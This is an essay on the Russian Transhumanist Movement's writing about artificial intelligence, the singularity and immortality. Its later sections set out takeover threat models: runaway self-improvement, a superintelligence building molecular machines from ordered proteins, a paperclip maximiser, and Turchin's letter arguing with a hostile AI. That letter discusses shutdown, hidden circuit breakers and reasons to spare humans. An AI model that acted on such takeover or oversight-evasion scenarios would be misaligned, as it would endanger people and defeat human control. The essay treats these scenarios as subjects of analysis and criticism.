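# The Russian Transhumanist Movement on artificial intelligence and the singularity

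## The movement, its founders and its writings

The Russian Transhumanist Movement (RTD, from the initials of *Rossiyskoe transgumanisticheskoe dvizhenie*) is a small Moscow organisation that dates from the early 2000s. Its members brought into Russian the ideas of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of body and mind. Their main interest was living forever, and foreigners who have heard of them have probably heard of KrioRus, the company that several of them set up to freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them. But the members also wrote and argued about artificial intelligence. They asked whether thinking machines would bring on a technological singularity, a point after which change becomes too fast or too strange to forecast, whether such machines would save people or kill them, and whether people would do better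 to strengthen their own minds. The RTD had no official doctrine on these questions.

The movement's founders were fairly clearly Danila Medvedev, Valeria Pride, Igor Artyukhov and Igor Kiriluk. Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on global risks from the same circle, recalled them as its organisers in a note prompted by Kiriluk's death in 2022. Medvedev, the most visible of the four, had a doctorate in finance and worked as a financial analyst before turning to immortality. Pride, who also goes by the surname Udalova, later ran KrioRus. Artyukhov is a biophysicist. Kiriluk translated the British philosopher David Pearce and cared most about "paradise engineering", the use of technology to abolish suffering.

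The founding date is less clear. Turchin put it at around 2003. *Трансгуманизм как общественное движение* ("Transhumanism as a Social Movement"), by the Russian academics Cheremnykh and Gubanov (2024), gives the same date and adds that the RTD grew out of the Russian Philosophical Society. *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, an admiring biography on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit, gives 2004 as the year Medvedev co-founded the movement. The anonymous and hostile RationalWiki article *Russian Transhumanist Movement* gives "circa 2005". Because the RTD developed from a circle of friends, it has no obvious founding date. Its seminar began only in 2005, which may explain the latest of these dates.

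### Ideas in translation

The Russian cosmists preached the hope of defeating death in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Cheremnykh and Gubanov trace a group of their modern followers, the Fedorov movement, back to 1993. But the RTD took most of its vocabulary from English, through a few translators.

Medvedev started in 2002 by translating the *Transhumanist FAQ* into Russian and posting it online. The FAQ is a primer that begins with "What is transhumanism?" and "What is a posthuman?". The World Transhumanist Association (WTA), the international body that the RTD later joined as a collective member, published it. The best-known version today, 2.1, bears the name of the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2003), who had founded the WTA with Pearce; Medvedev must have worked from an earlier one. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, a search for "transhumanism" in Russian at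 that time returned three results, all irrelevant. The number can't be checked now and presumably comes from Medvedev's own memory, but it is easy to believe that there was very little to read on the subject in Russian, and that whoever translated first strongly influenced which authors Russian readers met.

In 2003 Medvedev published the first Russian translation of *The Prospect of Immortality*, Robert Ettinger's founding book of cryonics. His own essay against Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that we may well be living inside a computer simulation, appeared the same year. Medvedev thought the argument contained serious mathematical and logical errors, so the translators did not accept every idea uncritically. Turchin later translated English writing on global risks into Russian, as Medvedev had done with writing on transhumanism in general.

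### The website, the seminar and television

The movement's first outlet was Bessmertie ("Immortality"), a website that D. Ryazanov had created. The RTD set out its mission on a later site, and the passage that Cheremnykh and Gubanov reproduce from it is one of the few statements made in the name of the whole membership. It affirms the value of each human life and the desirability of using science to develop the person without limit. It also warns that change is so fast, and the uncontrolled development of "supertechnologies" potentially so dangerous, that everyone has to choose between doing nothing, in which case humanity perishes, and building a splendid future together, "including for ourselves". The passage expresses hope and alarm about powerful technology in general. It does not name AI, though the members probably meant AI among other things. The same site also gave space to opponents,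 with a page of opinions on transhumanism under the heading "the most dangerous idea in the world", the verdict of the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.

The RTD's seminar should be the best source for what members thought about AI, since it ran from 2005 to 2012, most of the movement's active years. In *Technological Singularity as a Point of No Return*, the legal scholars Popova and Abramova (2018) cite the seminar's page on the RTD website, which they consulted in March 2018, but no particular talk. Their citation is good evidence that the seminar took place and that a record of it was still online six years after it ended. It doesn't show how often the speakers discussed AI or what they said. Session titles from those years are hard to find today, though copies may well survive in web archives or on members' own computers.

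The mailing list is even less well documented. The only evidence that it existed is the RationalWiki article, which focuses on quarrels over leadership and reports nothing from the list about AI.

The transhumanists also reached people outside their circle through parliament and television. On 21 March 2007 a group of them, including Medvedev, gave a presentation in the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, at the invitation of the Liberal Democratic Party of Russia. It was titled "Influence of science on the political situation in Russia. A view into the future", which leaves unclear whether it covered AI. From 2011, Medvedev wrote and presented a television series about the medium-term future, "Program for the Future", on the channel Science 2.0. It continued for two more years, with invited experts and a team of animators, and very likely had a larger audience than the seminar.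 By then Medvedev was turning towards software to help people think, and in 2012 he co-founded a company for that purpose, NeyroKod.

### What the founders wrote about AI

The most useful first-hand text from the seminar years is *Феномен NBIC-конвергенции. Реальность и ожидания* ("The Phenomenon of NBIC Convergence: Reality and Expectations"), an article that two of the founders, Pride and Medvedev, published in the journal *Filosofskie nauki* ("Philosophical Sciences") in 2008. They wrote it under their own names and did not mention the RTD. NBIC stands for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. They argue that these four fields now advance one another and will eventually merge into one. The article also defines three terms that the members' later arguments depend on.

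Strong AI, which Pride and Medvedev also call universal or human-level AI, is a machine intelligence that can learn by itself, create, work in any subject and talk freely with people. A single program that could take any desk job in an office, learn it as a new employee does and move to a different one the next month would qualify. A route planner would not, even if it always found the quickest road to the airport.

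Superintelligence is a mind that differs in quality from the human one. A chess program beats every grandmaster, but only at chess, whereas a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in law, physics, business and everything else. Pride and Medvedev expected both artificial intelligence and "posthuman" minds, the descendants of our own, to become superintelligent, so the term did not refer only to machines.

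Intelligence amplification, or augmentation, means increasing people's ability to think without building an independent machine mind. Pride and Medvedev stressed that this was already possible. Their examples included search engines, personal productivity systems, wearable electronics and nootropics, which are drugs people take to think better.

Pride and Medvedev expected strong AI to come from studying the brain. Computers had already made it possible to study the brain far better, and were beginning to simulate it. The Blue Brain project, a joint effort by IBM and the Swiss university EPFL, was modelling the columns of cells that make up the neocortex, and Pride and Medvedev reported expert estimates of a complete brain simulation by 2030–2040. They assumed this would also mean simulating the mind, personality and consciousness. Meanwhile, they expected cognitive science to "solve the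 riddle of the mind", after which engineers would probably build the principles it had found into strong AI.

The same forecast included amplification, in which programs that extend a person's thinking would grow into an "exocortex", an outer layer of the brain made of software. Elements of AI would later join the mind directly through brain–computer interfaces, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s. It would then be difficult to say whether someone had been amplified or had merged with an AI, and the 2008 article does not treat the two as competing approaches.

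The article's forecasts came largely from abroad. The date for brain simulation comes from *The Singularity Is Near* by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the date for merging with AI comes from a 1993 paper by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The claim that strong AI will be one of the century's two chief technical achievements, alongside molecular nanotechnology, comes from the blog of the American transhumanist Michael Anissimov. The Russians cited include A. L. Shamis, an AI specialist who thought that computer models of the brain might one day account for intuition, creativity and even humour. The article is evidence of what two founders believed and passed on, but it is weak independent evidence about the future because it adds no estimate of its own to those it cites.

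Pride and Medvedev write in a mostly confident tone. They predict that AI would direct large numbers of nanorobots in production, goods would cost almost nothing, and money and the state as we know it could in theory disappear. Most people would accept the changes and improve themselves. In one sentence, they admit that nobody yet knows whether this will lead to a stable and favourable condition, endless growth or "some kind of catastrophe". They do not say what the catastrophe might be or how anyone could prevent it.

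In the same year Pride and the social scientist Andrey Korotayev edited a 320-page collection whose title translates as *New Technologies and the Continuation of Human Evolution? The Transhumanist Project of the Future*. A. G. Medvedev, who reviewed it in *Технологические перспективы* ("Technological Prospects"), found it hard to say which branch of science the book belonged to. Medvedev read it as an attempt to work out the patterns of technical progress and its effects on economic and social life.

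Artyukhov's views are recorded in the slides of a later talk, Artyukhov (2018), *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence"), whose subtitle lists expectations, limits and dangers. The slides are not evidence of what anyone said at the seminar ten years earlier, but they are more precise about AI than the 2008 article. Artyukhov defines an intellectual task as one that people traditionally thought only a human could do, or one that a clever person does better than a stupid one, and AI as any system that can solve such tasks. Each way of building AI has its own limit. A system made of rules cannot solve a problem if its maker cannot write the rules, and a system that learns cannot solve one if there are no examples to learn from. Artyukhov put only a question mark next to hybrids and swarms of many systems.

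Artyukhov explained how the danger that Pride and Medvedev had left unexplained could arise. In his account, a hostile superintelligence could result from a design mistake or from somebody's malice or irresponsibility, not from a machine that "became aware of itself", wanted power or feared being switched off. Even a good one might be unreliable. People would hand over transport, energy and finance to it, grow dependent, "and then it breaks". His remedy was to have several superintelligences, or many, check one another's proposals for errors. They would have to be independent, with different designs and training histories, and people would need a procedure for deciding when the machines disagreed. The remedy suits breakdowns better than deception. In another scenario in the same talk, a superintelligence easily persuades people that its actions are right, and Artyukhov gives no reason in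 the slides why several of them would not do so together.

### How small the movement was, and how far to trust its self-description

No reliable membership figure exists. The RationalWiki article gives an unsourced guess of no more than 100 active participants, mainly in Moscow. Cheremnykh and Gubanov rank the RTD second only to the WTA in number of participants, but give no number for it. Their ranking contradicts their own figures, since they credit the WTA with over 6,000 members and another Russian group, the businessman Dmitry Itskov's "Russia 2045", with 47,701 people as of February 2024. The ranking may have been true before Itskov's movement started in 2011, or the RTD may have made the claim and others repeated it. A core of some dozens of people with a wider readership fits what is known, but this is only an estimate.

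Opinions differ on how much influence transhumanists have. Cheremnykh and Gubanov quote a critic, O. V. Polyakova, who describes organised transhumanists as something like a "club of interests" or even a "commercial enterprise", with ideas that appeal only to the like-minded. Cheremnykh and Gubanov disagree, and hold that transhumanism already has a noticeable influence on culture. But both sides are discussing transhumanists in general, and neither measures what the RTD achieved.

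The movement's supporters make much bigger claims. The Lifeboat Foundation credits Medvedev with helping to make immortality and intelligence enhancement "known and acceptable in Russia", and says that thanks to him even Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, now understands what transhumanism is. Kirill did define the word quite competently in a speech in October 2022, but he also called the teaching dangerous and unacceptable, so the speech is poor evidence of acceptance. Nothing connects his knowledge of transhumanism with Medvedev. OpenExO's *Danila Medvedev*, a speakers' agency profile, is an advertisement meant to get Medvedev hired.

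It seems reasonable to believe these sources on matters an outsider could in principle check, such as a date in the Duma, a television series or a published translation, and to discount their claims about influence. Even a current job title needs care. The caption to a news agency photograph of a Moscow symposium in November 2024, Pitalev's (2024) *Inventing the Future symposium*, still described Medvedev as co-founder of the RTD, twelve years after the seminar had ended. The caption is evidence of Medvedev's reputation, but not of whether the organisation was still active.

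## The technological singularity as a forecast

Pride and Medvedev took dates for their 2008 article from both Kurzweil and Vinge, who meant different things by the singularity. A third meaning, the intelligence explosion, is often mixed in with theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on the risks of AI, found this annoying and distinguished the three. The differences matter when judging whether a forecast has come true.

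In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. He argued that once technology produces minds greater than our own, the models people use to think about the future stop working. Yudkowsky explains this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. The limit applies only to what happens after such minds arrive. Vinge said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He based this forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also said he might be wrong if single neurons did far more computing than most experts believed. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that never "woke up".

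Kurzweil's singularity is a forecast based on exponential trends in technology. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, lists some of them, including the growing power of computer chips, the speed of the internet, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. By extending such trends, Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045. Anyone can check the trends year by year, so this meaning of the singularity is the easiest to test, and it is also easy to dispute. Korotayev, who edited the 2008 collection with Pride, co-wrote a study that put the singularity in 2106. In an interview with IQ.HSE, the magazine of a Moscow university, he argued that global acceleration was already over, so in his version the singularity is not the high point of progress.

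The intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which a machine that can design better machines sets off runaway improvement. The idea does not depend on a predicted date or a smooth curve of progress. More recently, *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguished an explosion that needs only better software from those that also need AI to improve the design or production of chips.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that the mild versions of these ideas support one another, while the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's chip trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's view that nobody could predict that far. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then have outpaced the old trend.

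Artyukhov's 2018 slides are the clearest example of an RTD founder using the term, and they combine at least two of its meanings. Under the heading "Singularity (after V. Vinge)", Artyukhov described people creating an AI more powerful than themselves, which creates a more powerful one, and so on until an "event horizon" beyond which nobody can foresee or deliberately influence events. This combines an intelligence explosion with Vinge's horizon, and it is a fair reading of Vinge, who had himself quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion. Artyukhov added that the future is arriving faster and faster, which is closer to Kurzweil, but he gave no date. He thought exact prediction impossible, and noted that a computer had beaten a Go champion ten years ahead of the forecasts. He also wrote that the future is not fixed and depends on what people do or fail to do now, though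 on his account they can deliberately influence it only before the horizon.

### Medvedev's combined model

Medvedev explained his approach in Realnoe Vremya's interview *Futurologist Medvedev about cryonics, immortality and pandemic* (probably from 2021, since he speaks of 2022 as still to come). He said that futurologists work with models, small theories of how the world operates, and that most people pick one they like without looking at it too critically. In one of these, the transhumanist model, people become immortal, connect computers to their brains, and build artificial intelligence and nanorobots. Medvedev called it "sheer mythology, the model of the future".

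Medvedev probably didn't mean this as a renunciation, though it sounds like one. When the interviewer asked whether he supported cyborgisation, cryonics or immortality, he answered "All of them" and added head transplants. The published English is also clumsy, so we shouldn't read much into a single word. He seems to have meant that transhumanism is a useful but incomplete story about the future, which people mistake for a description of what will happen.

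The model he set beside it comes from *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study which warned that a growing economy would exhaust the planet's resources. Medvedev said his task was to combine the two, and asked what the world would be like if the singularity, AI and nanorobots coexisted with resources running out. He did not say which version of the singularity he meant. It can hardly have been Vinge's strict version, because then nobody could say what such a world would be like.

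His own answer was that humanity is at a crossroads. If it develops slowly, "everything will die, collapse", but if it manages to develop radical technologies, there may be other ways forward.

Medvedev gave no numbers, but a hypothetical example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a country has cheap fuel for another thirty years and, at its present pace of research, needs forty to develop a replacement. The fuel will run out ten years too soon, and by then the country may not be able to afford the laboratories. If research goes 50 percent faster, the replacement will be ready about three years before the fuel runs out.

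On Medvedev's model, going slowly is not automatically safe, because the world will not stay in roughly its present state during the delay, as people who want to delay a dangerous technology often assume. The singularity is not inevitable on his model either, since all the competitors can run out of resources before any of them reaches it. Vinge, by contrast, thought that the singularity would happen if it was possible, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a law against it only lets someone else get there first. Even fast progress guarantees nothing in Medvedev's version, since he said only that other paths would be open.

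Nazaretyan (2017), a historian of global crises, reached a similar picture in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* by extending the long acceleration of biological and human history. He reported that it leads to a "polyfurcation" around the middle of the century, a point where history can branch in several directions. Unlike Nazaretyan, Medvedev gave no date, and he did not say how slow is too slow or which resource runs out first. Without these details, it is impossible to tell whether the world is currently on the road to collapse.

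The radical technologies Medvedev named were "atomic production" and nanotechnology, not AI. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, he also supported an "aggressive (but of course risk-aware)" effort to build things atom by atom. He was angry at a writer who wanted the subject studied quietly for its dangers, and complained that this treated preventing collapse from resource depletion as worthless. Medvedev founded NanoLab, which makes virtual-reality software for designing molecular machines, so he had a professional interest in the case for nanotechnology. He may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want the missing numbers.

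In the part of the interview most relevant to Kurzweil, Medvedev admitted that transhumanists had thought the trends would be unstoppable if they continued, and that "this did not turn out to be true". He gave the artificial heart as an example. By his account, its American developers in 2000 had permission to test it on only ten calves, so they missed faults that they discovered when they moved on to twelve human patients. Two decades later such hearts were still not in mass use. Everybody had heard of cryonics, but no large medical or financial organisation thought that introducing it was its job. Medvedev contrasted this with the nineteenth-century hygienists, who campaigned for clean water and light in houses until they had a politically powerful movement.

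The choice in Medvedev's model is practical and concerns who campaigns, who pays and what regulators allow. *От неолуддизма к трансгуманизму* ("From Neo-Luddism to Transhumanism"), by the Moscow philosopher Emelin, describes a transhumanist who sees the development of technology as a cure for all of humanity's problems. Medvedev hoped for much the same cure but, unlike this transhumanist, did not expect it to arrive by itself.

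### Foresight instead of forecasting

Medvedev also joined a debate about funding forecasting on the same forum, apparently in 2026. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a former top-ranked player on the prediction market Manifold, started the debate by arguing that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting with no tangible results. In a related thread, *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, Medvedev agreed and proposed moving the money to neighbouring fields such as foresight. He called foresight a "formerly great practice from the 1960s" and a more advanced way of working with the future than extrapolation or forecasting.

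A forecaster gives a definite event a probability, such as a 40 per cent chance that a machine will pass a certain test by 2030, and can later be scored on it. Foresight is looser. In *Macro-Prospection*, the Australian futurist Voros (2012) defines it as purposeful thinking that creates "images" of the future. He classes these as possible, plausible, probable or preferable, and only the probable ones resemble a forecast.

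Another user asked Medvedev what would count as success, and pointed out that British and American officials, safety teams at AI companies and large charitable funds had all used forecasts in their decisions. Medvedev replied that he wanted to count the decisions that forecasting had determined, not just informed, in the way that research on lead brought about the ban on leaded petrol. Foresight doesn't obviously meet this demanding standard. Medvedev himself explained in the Realnoe Vremya interview why nobody in government listens to futurologists.

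Medvedev's best example of foresight is the pandemic. He said that he had warned of one in a lecture for the oil company Gazprom Neft in late 2019, almost three weeks before the first infection in Wuhan. When the interviewer pressed him on what exactly he had predicted, he said that a pandemic could happen, and that it was impossible to say when or how many people would die. His list of dangers also included an asteroid strike and an explosion on the Sun. The warning may still have been worth heeding. A hospital can rehearse for a power cut without knowing when it will happen, and Medvedev described futurology similarly, as a chance to experience shock and confusion in advance. But the prediction could hardly have failed, because a pandemic would still have been possible even if none had occurred in 2020.

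Most of what Medvedev said about the singularity has the same form. The only part that could turn out false is the claim that slow development ends in collapse. He would have been wrong if the world went another century without radical nanotechnology and still prospered, but since he set no deadline, he could always reply that the collapse was still coming.

Forecasters who make specific predictions risk more embarrassment, but they can learn from their errors. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies such predictions, wrote in reply to the original post that most forecasters seemed so far to have substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities. Nobody could have discovered this if the forecasters had predicted only that AI might improve.

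Medvedev gave Realnoe Vremya no date for strong AI, and the dates in the 2008 article were other people's. The closest he came was a timetable he gave in 2025 for a contest between people and machines. The Lifeboat Foundation also recommends his essay "AI — will this time be different?", which is now hard to find. The title suggests that he had the field's earlier disappointments in mind. Vinge had acknowledged the same problem in 1993, when he repeated a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, and he gave his own dates for that reason. It is unclear from the title whether Medvedev did the same in his essay.

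### The 2045 congress

The boldest Russian timetable came from Russia 2045, which Dmitry Itskov founded in February 2011. Cheremnykh and Gubanov list it and the RTD as separate organisations, but the two are easy to confuse because writers also use "the Russian transhumanist movement" for everyone in the country with such views. The anthropologist Bernstein (2015) uses the phrase in this wide sense in *Freeze, die, come to life*, and describes cryonics and robotic bodies as competing routes to immortality within the movement. KrioRus took the first route by freezing people, and Itskov favoured the second because he wanted to move human minds into machines.

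Itskov's plan had four stages. People would control a robotic body with their thoughts by 2020, a human brain would survive inside one by 2025, a computer would model a person's brain and consciousness by 2035, and people would have bodies made of light by 2045. He presented the plan at the first Global Future 2045 congress, in Moscow on 17–20 February 2012. According to *Life extension for all* (2012), a short news report, about 500 people attended. Kurzweil, one of the speakers, called the time-frames "quite reasonable". He said that every new iPhone and every advance in biology would help such a project.

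2045 was Kurzweil's own date for the singularity, so he was not an independent judge. His reasoning also shows where the curve is weakest, since better telephones are evidence of progress in electronics but not much evidence of progress toward keeping a brain alive outside its body. Medvedev reportedly saw "nothing groundbreaking" at the congress, but the remark is hard to trace to its source. His comments to Realnoe Vremya about trends that stopped are much firmer evidence of where he and Kurzweil differed, though he made them nine years later, with hindsight.

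The congress also brought together the two models that Medvedev later tried to combine. In his slides for the event, Voros asked whether scarcer energy would end industrial civilisation or whether a dense new source such as fusion would be found in time. Sociostudies' *On the February 17-20, 2012, International Congress "Global Future 2045" was held* (2012) records that on the last day participants could sign Itskov's resolution on immortality, a manifesto by the American professor Barry Rodrigue, or both. Rodrigue feared that people would use the belief that "technology will save us" to justify consuming the natural world. He wanted global review and regulation of new technology, and singled out nanotechnology as potentially devastating. Medvedev shared the worry about resources but concluded that nanotechnology should be developed faster.

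Itskov held a second congress in New York in 2013, and Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) still gave 2045 as the deadline for digital immortality. The geneticist George Church, one of the speakers, complained that the plan was not a real road map. Some of the reporting came from the organisers' side. Koene signed *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York* as the initiative's science director.

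Itskov's plan set checkable dates, and the first two have passed. No thought-controlled robotic double was in common use by 2020, and no robot housed a living human brain by 2025. These failures count against Kurzweil's judgement of the project and fit Medvedev's view that trends alone do not produce technologies. They are poor evidence about strong AI, because both stages depended on robotics, surgery and brain interfaces, and could have failed however quickly machine intelligence improved.

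## Strong AI as a route to immortality and a cause of catastrophe

Pride and Medvedev wrote in 2008 that progress might end in "some kind of catastrophe", but did not elaborate. By about the same time, Alexey Turchin had translated into Russian a detailed account of what the catastrophe might be. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Alexei Valerievich Turchin*, a profile from his time at Moscow State University, describes him as an active participant in the RTD who had studied physics and art history and was responsible for all the Russian translations on the foundation's site. It also says he was still working on a book that came out in 2008, so the translation probably dates from that year or earlier.

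He translated several works on human extinction. One covers the systematic errors people make when they judge risks. Another introduces the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the sequence of all human births that humanity may not last much longer. The important one for AI is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a collection that Oxford University Press published two years later.

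Turchin's own book, *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008), was similarly broad, covering AI as one of several risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century. It came out through Lulu, a self-publishing company, but the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, included it in a list of publications.

### The argument Turchin translated

Yudkowsky opens his paper by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He then makes his argument in four steps.

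The first is self-improvement. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9 more, one improvement starts a chain of about ten in all, and then the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the process keeps growing, and after fifty rounds each round brings more than a hundred improvements. The two machines might look almost the same beforehand. Yudkowsky called the threshold "criticality", as in a nuclear reactor. He thought a sharp jump in intelligence was the most likely outcome, though he declined to put narrow limits on his confidence.

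The next step is a rapid gain in power. A mind that runs a million times faster than ours would do about 19,500 years of thinking in a week, but it would still have to wait for humans to build things, so it would look for a faster way. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI works out how proteins fold, has laboratories make some to order and send them by courier, and uses them to assemble simple molecular machines that can build better ones. He guessed that this would take about a week, but stressed that it was only the best plan he could think of and that a cleverer mind would find a better one. This makes the argument hard to test, and hard to refute by finding a fault in the plan.

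A strong AI's goals need not include human welfare. The usual example is an AI whose only purpose is to make paperclips. It has no reason to hate people, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips.

Yudkowsky's remedy was Friendly AI, his term for AI with goals that are reliably good for people. The first AI to pass the threshold has to be Friendly because it may settle the outcome for everyone else, as humans did for chimpanzees by developing technology slightly earlier. Laws and professional norms can work if most researchers obey them and the rest can do only limited damage, but not if one careless laboratory can destroy the world. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a pack, where the ace of clubs is bound to turn up eventually. He recommended preparing for a sudden jump in any case, because the preparation would still be useful if progress were slow, whereas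 a plan that relied on slow progress would fail completely if the jump came.

In the same paper, Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI with molecular machines to get rid of disease in general, not just cancer, because it could in effect reprogram living cells. This prospect mattered greatly to people whose main interest was living forever. Yudkowsky also warned that people who cause a catastrophe need not be evil. His example, familiar to Turchin's readers, was the first communists, idealists who did not have Soviet Russia to learn from.

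These ideas date from the 2000s, and parts of them have held up better than others. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving AI, as the first step requires, but they do it under human direction and using vast numbers of chips, which is why *Three types of intelligence explosion* does not treat software as the only factor. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins have existed for several years, and nothing like Yudkowsky's molecular machines has followed, though these programs are narrow tools and not the general intelligence he had in mind.

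Turchin also applied the idea to a far-fetched case involving aliens. In "Is SETI dangerous?", an article about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, he argued that if a small program can grow into a powerful AI, a distant civilisation could send such a program by radio. The signal would start with a video in which the aliens taught us their language and promised great benefits to anyone who ran the code. A young civilisation that believed them would destroy itself by running it.

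### Immortality or catastrophe

In 2013 Turchin and Mikhail Batin, a Russian campaigner for life extension, published *Футурология. XXI век: бессмертие или глобальная катастрофа?* ("Futurology. The 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe?"). They argue that this century will bring one or the other. AI is the clearest example, because a superintelligence able to stop people ageing would also be able to kill them all, and which it did would depend mainly on its goals.

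The dilemma between immortality and catastrophe describes well what a superintelligence might do, but it leaves out several possibilities. AI research could stall and leave people with better medicine and ordinary lifespans. Resources could run out first, as Medvedev feared. Both outcomes could also happen, for example if people defeated ageing in 2060 and died in a war between machines in 2090.

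The philosopher Nikiforov (2021), in *Какое будущее ждет человечество?* ("What Future Awaits Humanity?"), examined scenarios from Fukuyama, the Club of Rome and the transhumanists, and concluded that all of them forecast the end of humanity. He was replying to transhumanists in general, but applied to Turchin and Batin, his conclusion would mean that their two futures, immortality and catastrophe, are less different than they look, presumably because beings who have left their bodies behind are no longer human. Most transhumanists would answer that staying alive matters more to them than being called human.

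Anyone who accepts the dilemma has to decide how quickly to pursue superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of some 8 billion. If a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay means losing about 0.75 per cent of humanity. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. The choice therefore depends on whether an extra year of safety research would reduce the risk by that much. If future generations count too, the case for waiting is much stronger.

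One way to avoid the choice is to keep people alive by other means while AI develops. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, a 2017 paper by Batin, Turchin and three colleagues, describes three stages in which AI itself could help.

The narrow AI of the time could already look for signs of ageing in the body, tailor treatments to individual patients and search for combinations of geroprotectors, which are drugs that slow ageing. Computers are useful for the last task because a hundred candidate drugs make 161,700 possible groups of three, far too many to test on mice one by one. The paper expressed the hope that such work would bring people already alive to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year, or at least keep them alive until better AI arrived.

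Once AI came close to the human level, it would work mainly through brain–computer interfaces, devices in the body, and assistants that could diagnose and treat illness without a doctor. At the last stage, which the paper describes as speculative, superintelligence might copy minds into computers or build bodies by nanotechnology, and the probability of death would fall almost to zero.

It also concludes that a superintelligence that grew out of medical AI would be intrinsically safer than one from, say, military AI, because medicine already aims at human benefit and because medical AI might make people part of the superintelligence through brain augmentation, uploading and a network of self-improving humans.

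A hospital's AI is probably safer than an army's, but calling it "intrinsically" safer is too strong. Yudkowsky argued that a good purpose does not guarantee good goals. A machine ordered to minimise deaths might keep everybody sedated in bed. A program that can tell which molecules are harmless can also search for harmful ones. The claim about merging with AI is more interesting, because people who were part of a superintelligence would have some say in what it did. But this depends on brain interfaces or uploading arriving before a separate machine becomes superintelligent, and the paper puts uploading at the final stage.

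### Turchin's letter to a hostile AI

Turchin did not expect anyone to complete a theory of AI safety and persuade every laboratory to adopt it in time. He therefore addressed the AI directly in *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), an open letter on the internet, parts of which date from 2017. The letter tries to convince a paperclip maximiser that it will make more paperclips if it leaves people alive. This approach requires no access to the AI's code and no cooperation from its builders. The intended reader is a "Young AI", which is already cleverer than people and improving itself but not yet superintelligent. Turchin thought this the most dangerous stage, because the AI has rivals to beat and people may still try to stop it.

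He assumed that any AI trying to improve itself would read what people had written about AI, and he worried that books and papers warning of a takeover would also teach it how to carry one out. One of his examples was the Yudkowsky paper he had translated into Russian. He also listed philosophical ideas that a young AI might take too literally, among them criticism of Bostrom's simulation argument, which would presumably include Medvedev's 2003 essay.

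The assumption about reading has held up. Developers now give language models huge quantities of text from the internet to train on. Turchin also predicted that an AI able to understand simple language and the context of the outside world would appear between 2022 and 2024, which was about right.

Turchin's central argument is that an AI should spare people in case it is in a simulation whose owner will switch it off if it kills them. Let *c* be the share of its resources that the AI would spend on keeping people alive and happy, and *p* the probability that it is in such a simulation. The AI achieves 1 − *c* of what it otherwise could if it spares people and 1 − *p* on average if it kills them, so it should spare them whenever *p* is greater than *c*. Turchin suggested one millionth for *c*, which would still give people the energy of 100,000 stars if the AI controlled a galaxy. With that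 value, even an AI that was 99.999 per cent sure nobody was testing it should spare people.

To explain why an AI might suspect it was being tested, Turchin built on a public promise that Rolf Nelson made in 2007. Nelson promised that if people ever created a Friendly AI, it would run copies of hostile AIs in simulated worlds and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A hostile AI could not then be sure whether it was an original or a copy. Turchin pointed out that a hostile AI might doubt that Nelson would ever have a Friendly AI to ask, so he tried to remove the need for one. In his version, there may be an unknown number of simulations nested inside one another, so breaking out of one never proves that the AI has reached the real world. He put the chance that the AI is in a simulation above 50 per cent, and perhaps above 99, if it accepts Bostrom's reasoning.

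That figure supports the argument less than it seems to, because most conceivable simulations are not tests of benevolence. The owner might be studying economic history, or might be a paperclip maximiser looking for a worthy successor. If the owner would punish the AI for sparing people with probability *r*, the AI should spare them only if *p* is greater than roughly *c* + *r*. With *c* at one millionth, the decision depends almost entirely on whether *p* exceeds *r*, and nobody knows how to estimate either. Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, since one can imagine a god who punishes believers.

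Turchin knew the objection and replied that the two sides are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can kill them later if it finds a reason, but it cannot undo killing them. This is a good reason to wait, but a weaker one to spare people for ever. The AI might also keep its options open with fewer resources by storing a few brain scans and some DNA. Turchin evidently saw this, since one of his last sections is titled "Kill us in reversible way". He also hoped the AI would read the letter early in its rise, though he accepted that this is the only time when the two main reasons to kill people, the threat they pose and the atoms they contain, matter.

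The letter's other arguments do not depend on a simulation. People may have hidden circuit breakers in the AI, and it could set them off by looking for them. It may also have misunderstood its goals, in which case only its creators can correct them. This should persuade an AI that wants to do what its creators meant, but not a true paperclip maximiser, which wants paperclips regardless. A more persuasive argument is that an AI which rewrites itself faces the same problem people face with it, since the new version may not share its goals. It therefore has a selfish reason to improve slowly, by learning and buying hardware. Turchin conceded that competition with other AIs might force it to hurry, and he urged all of them to cooperate.

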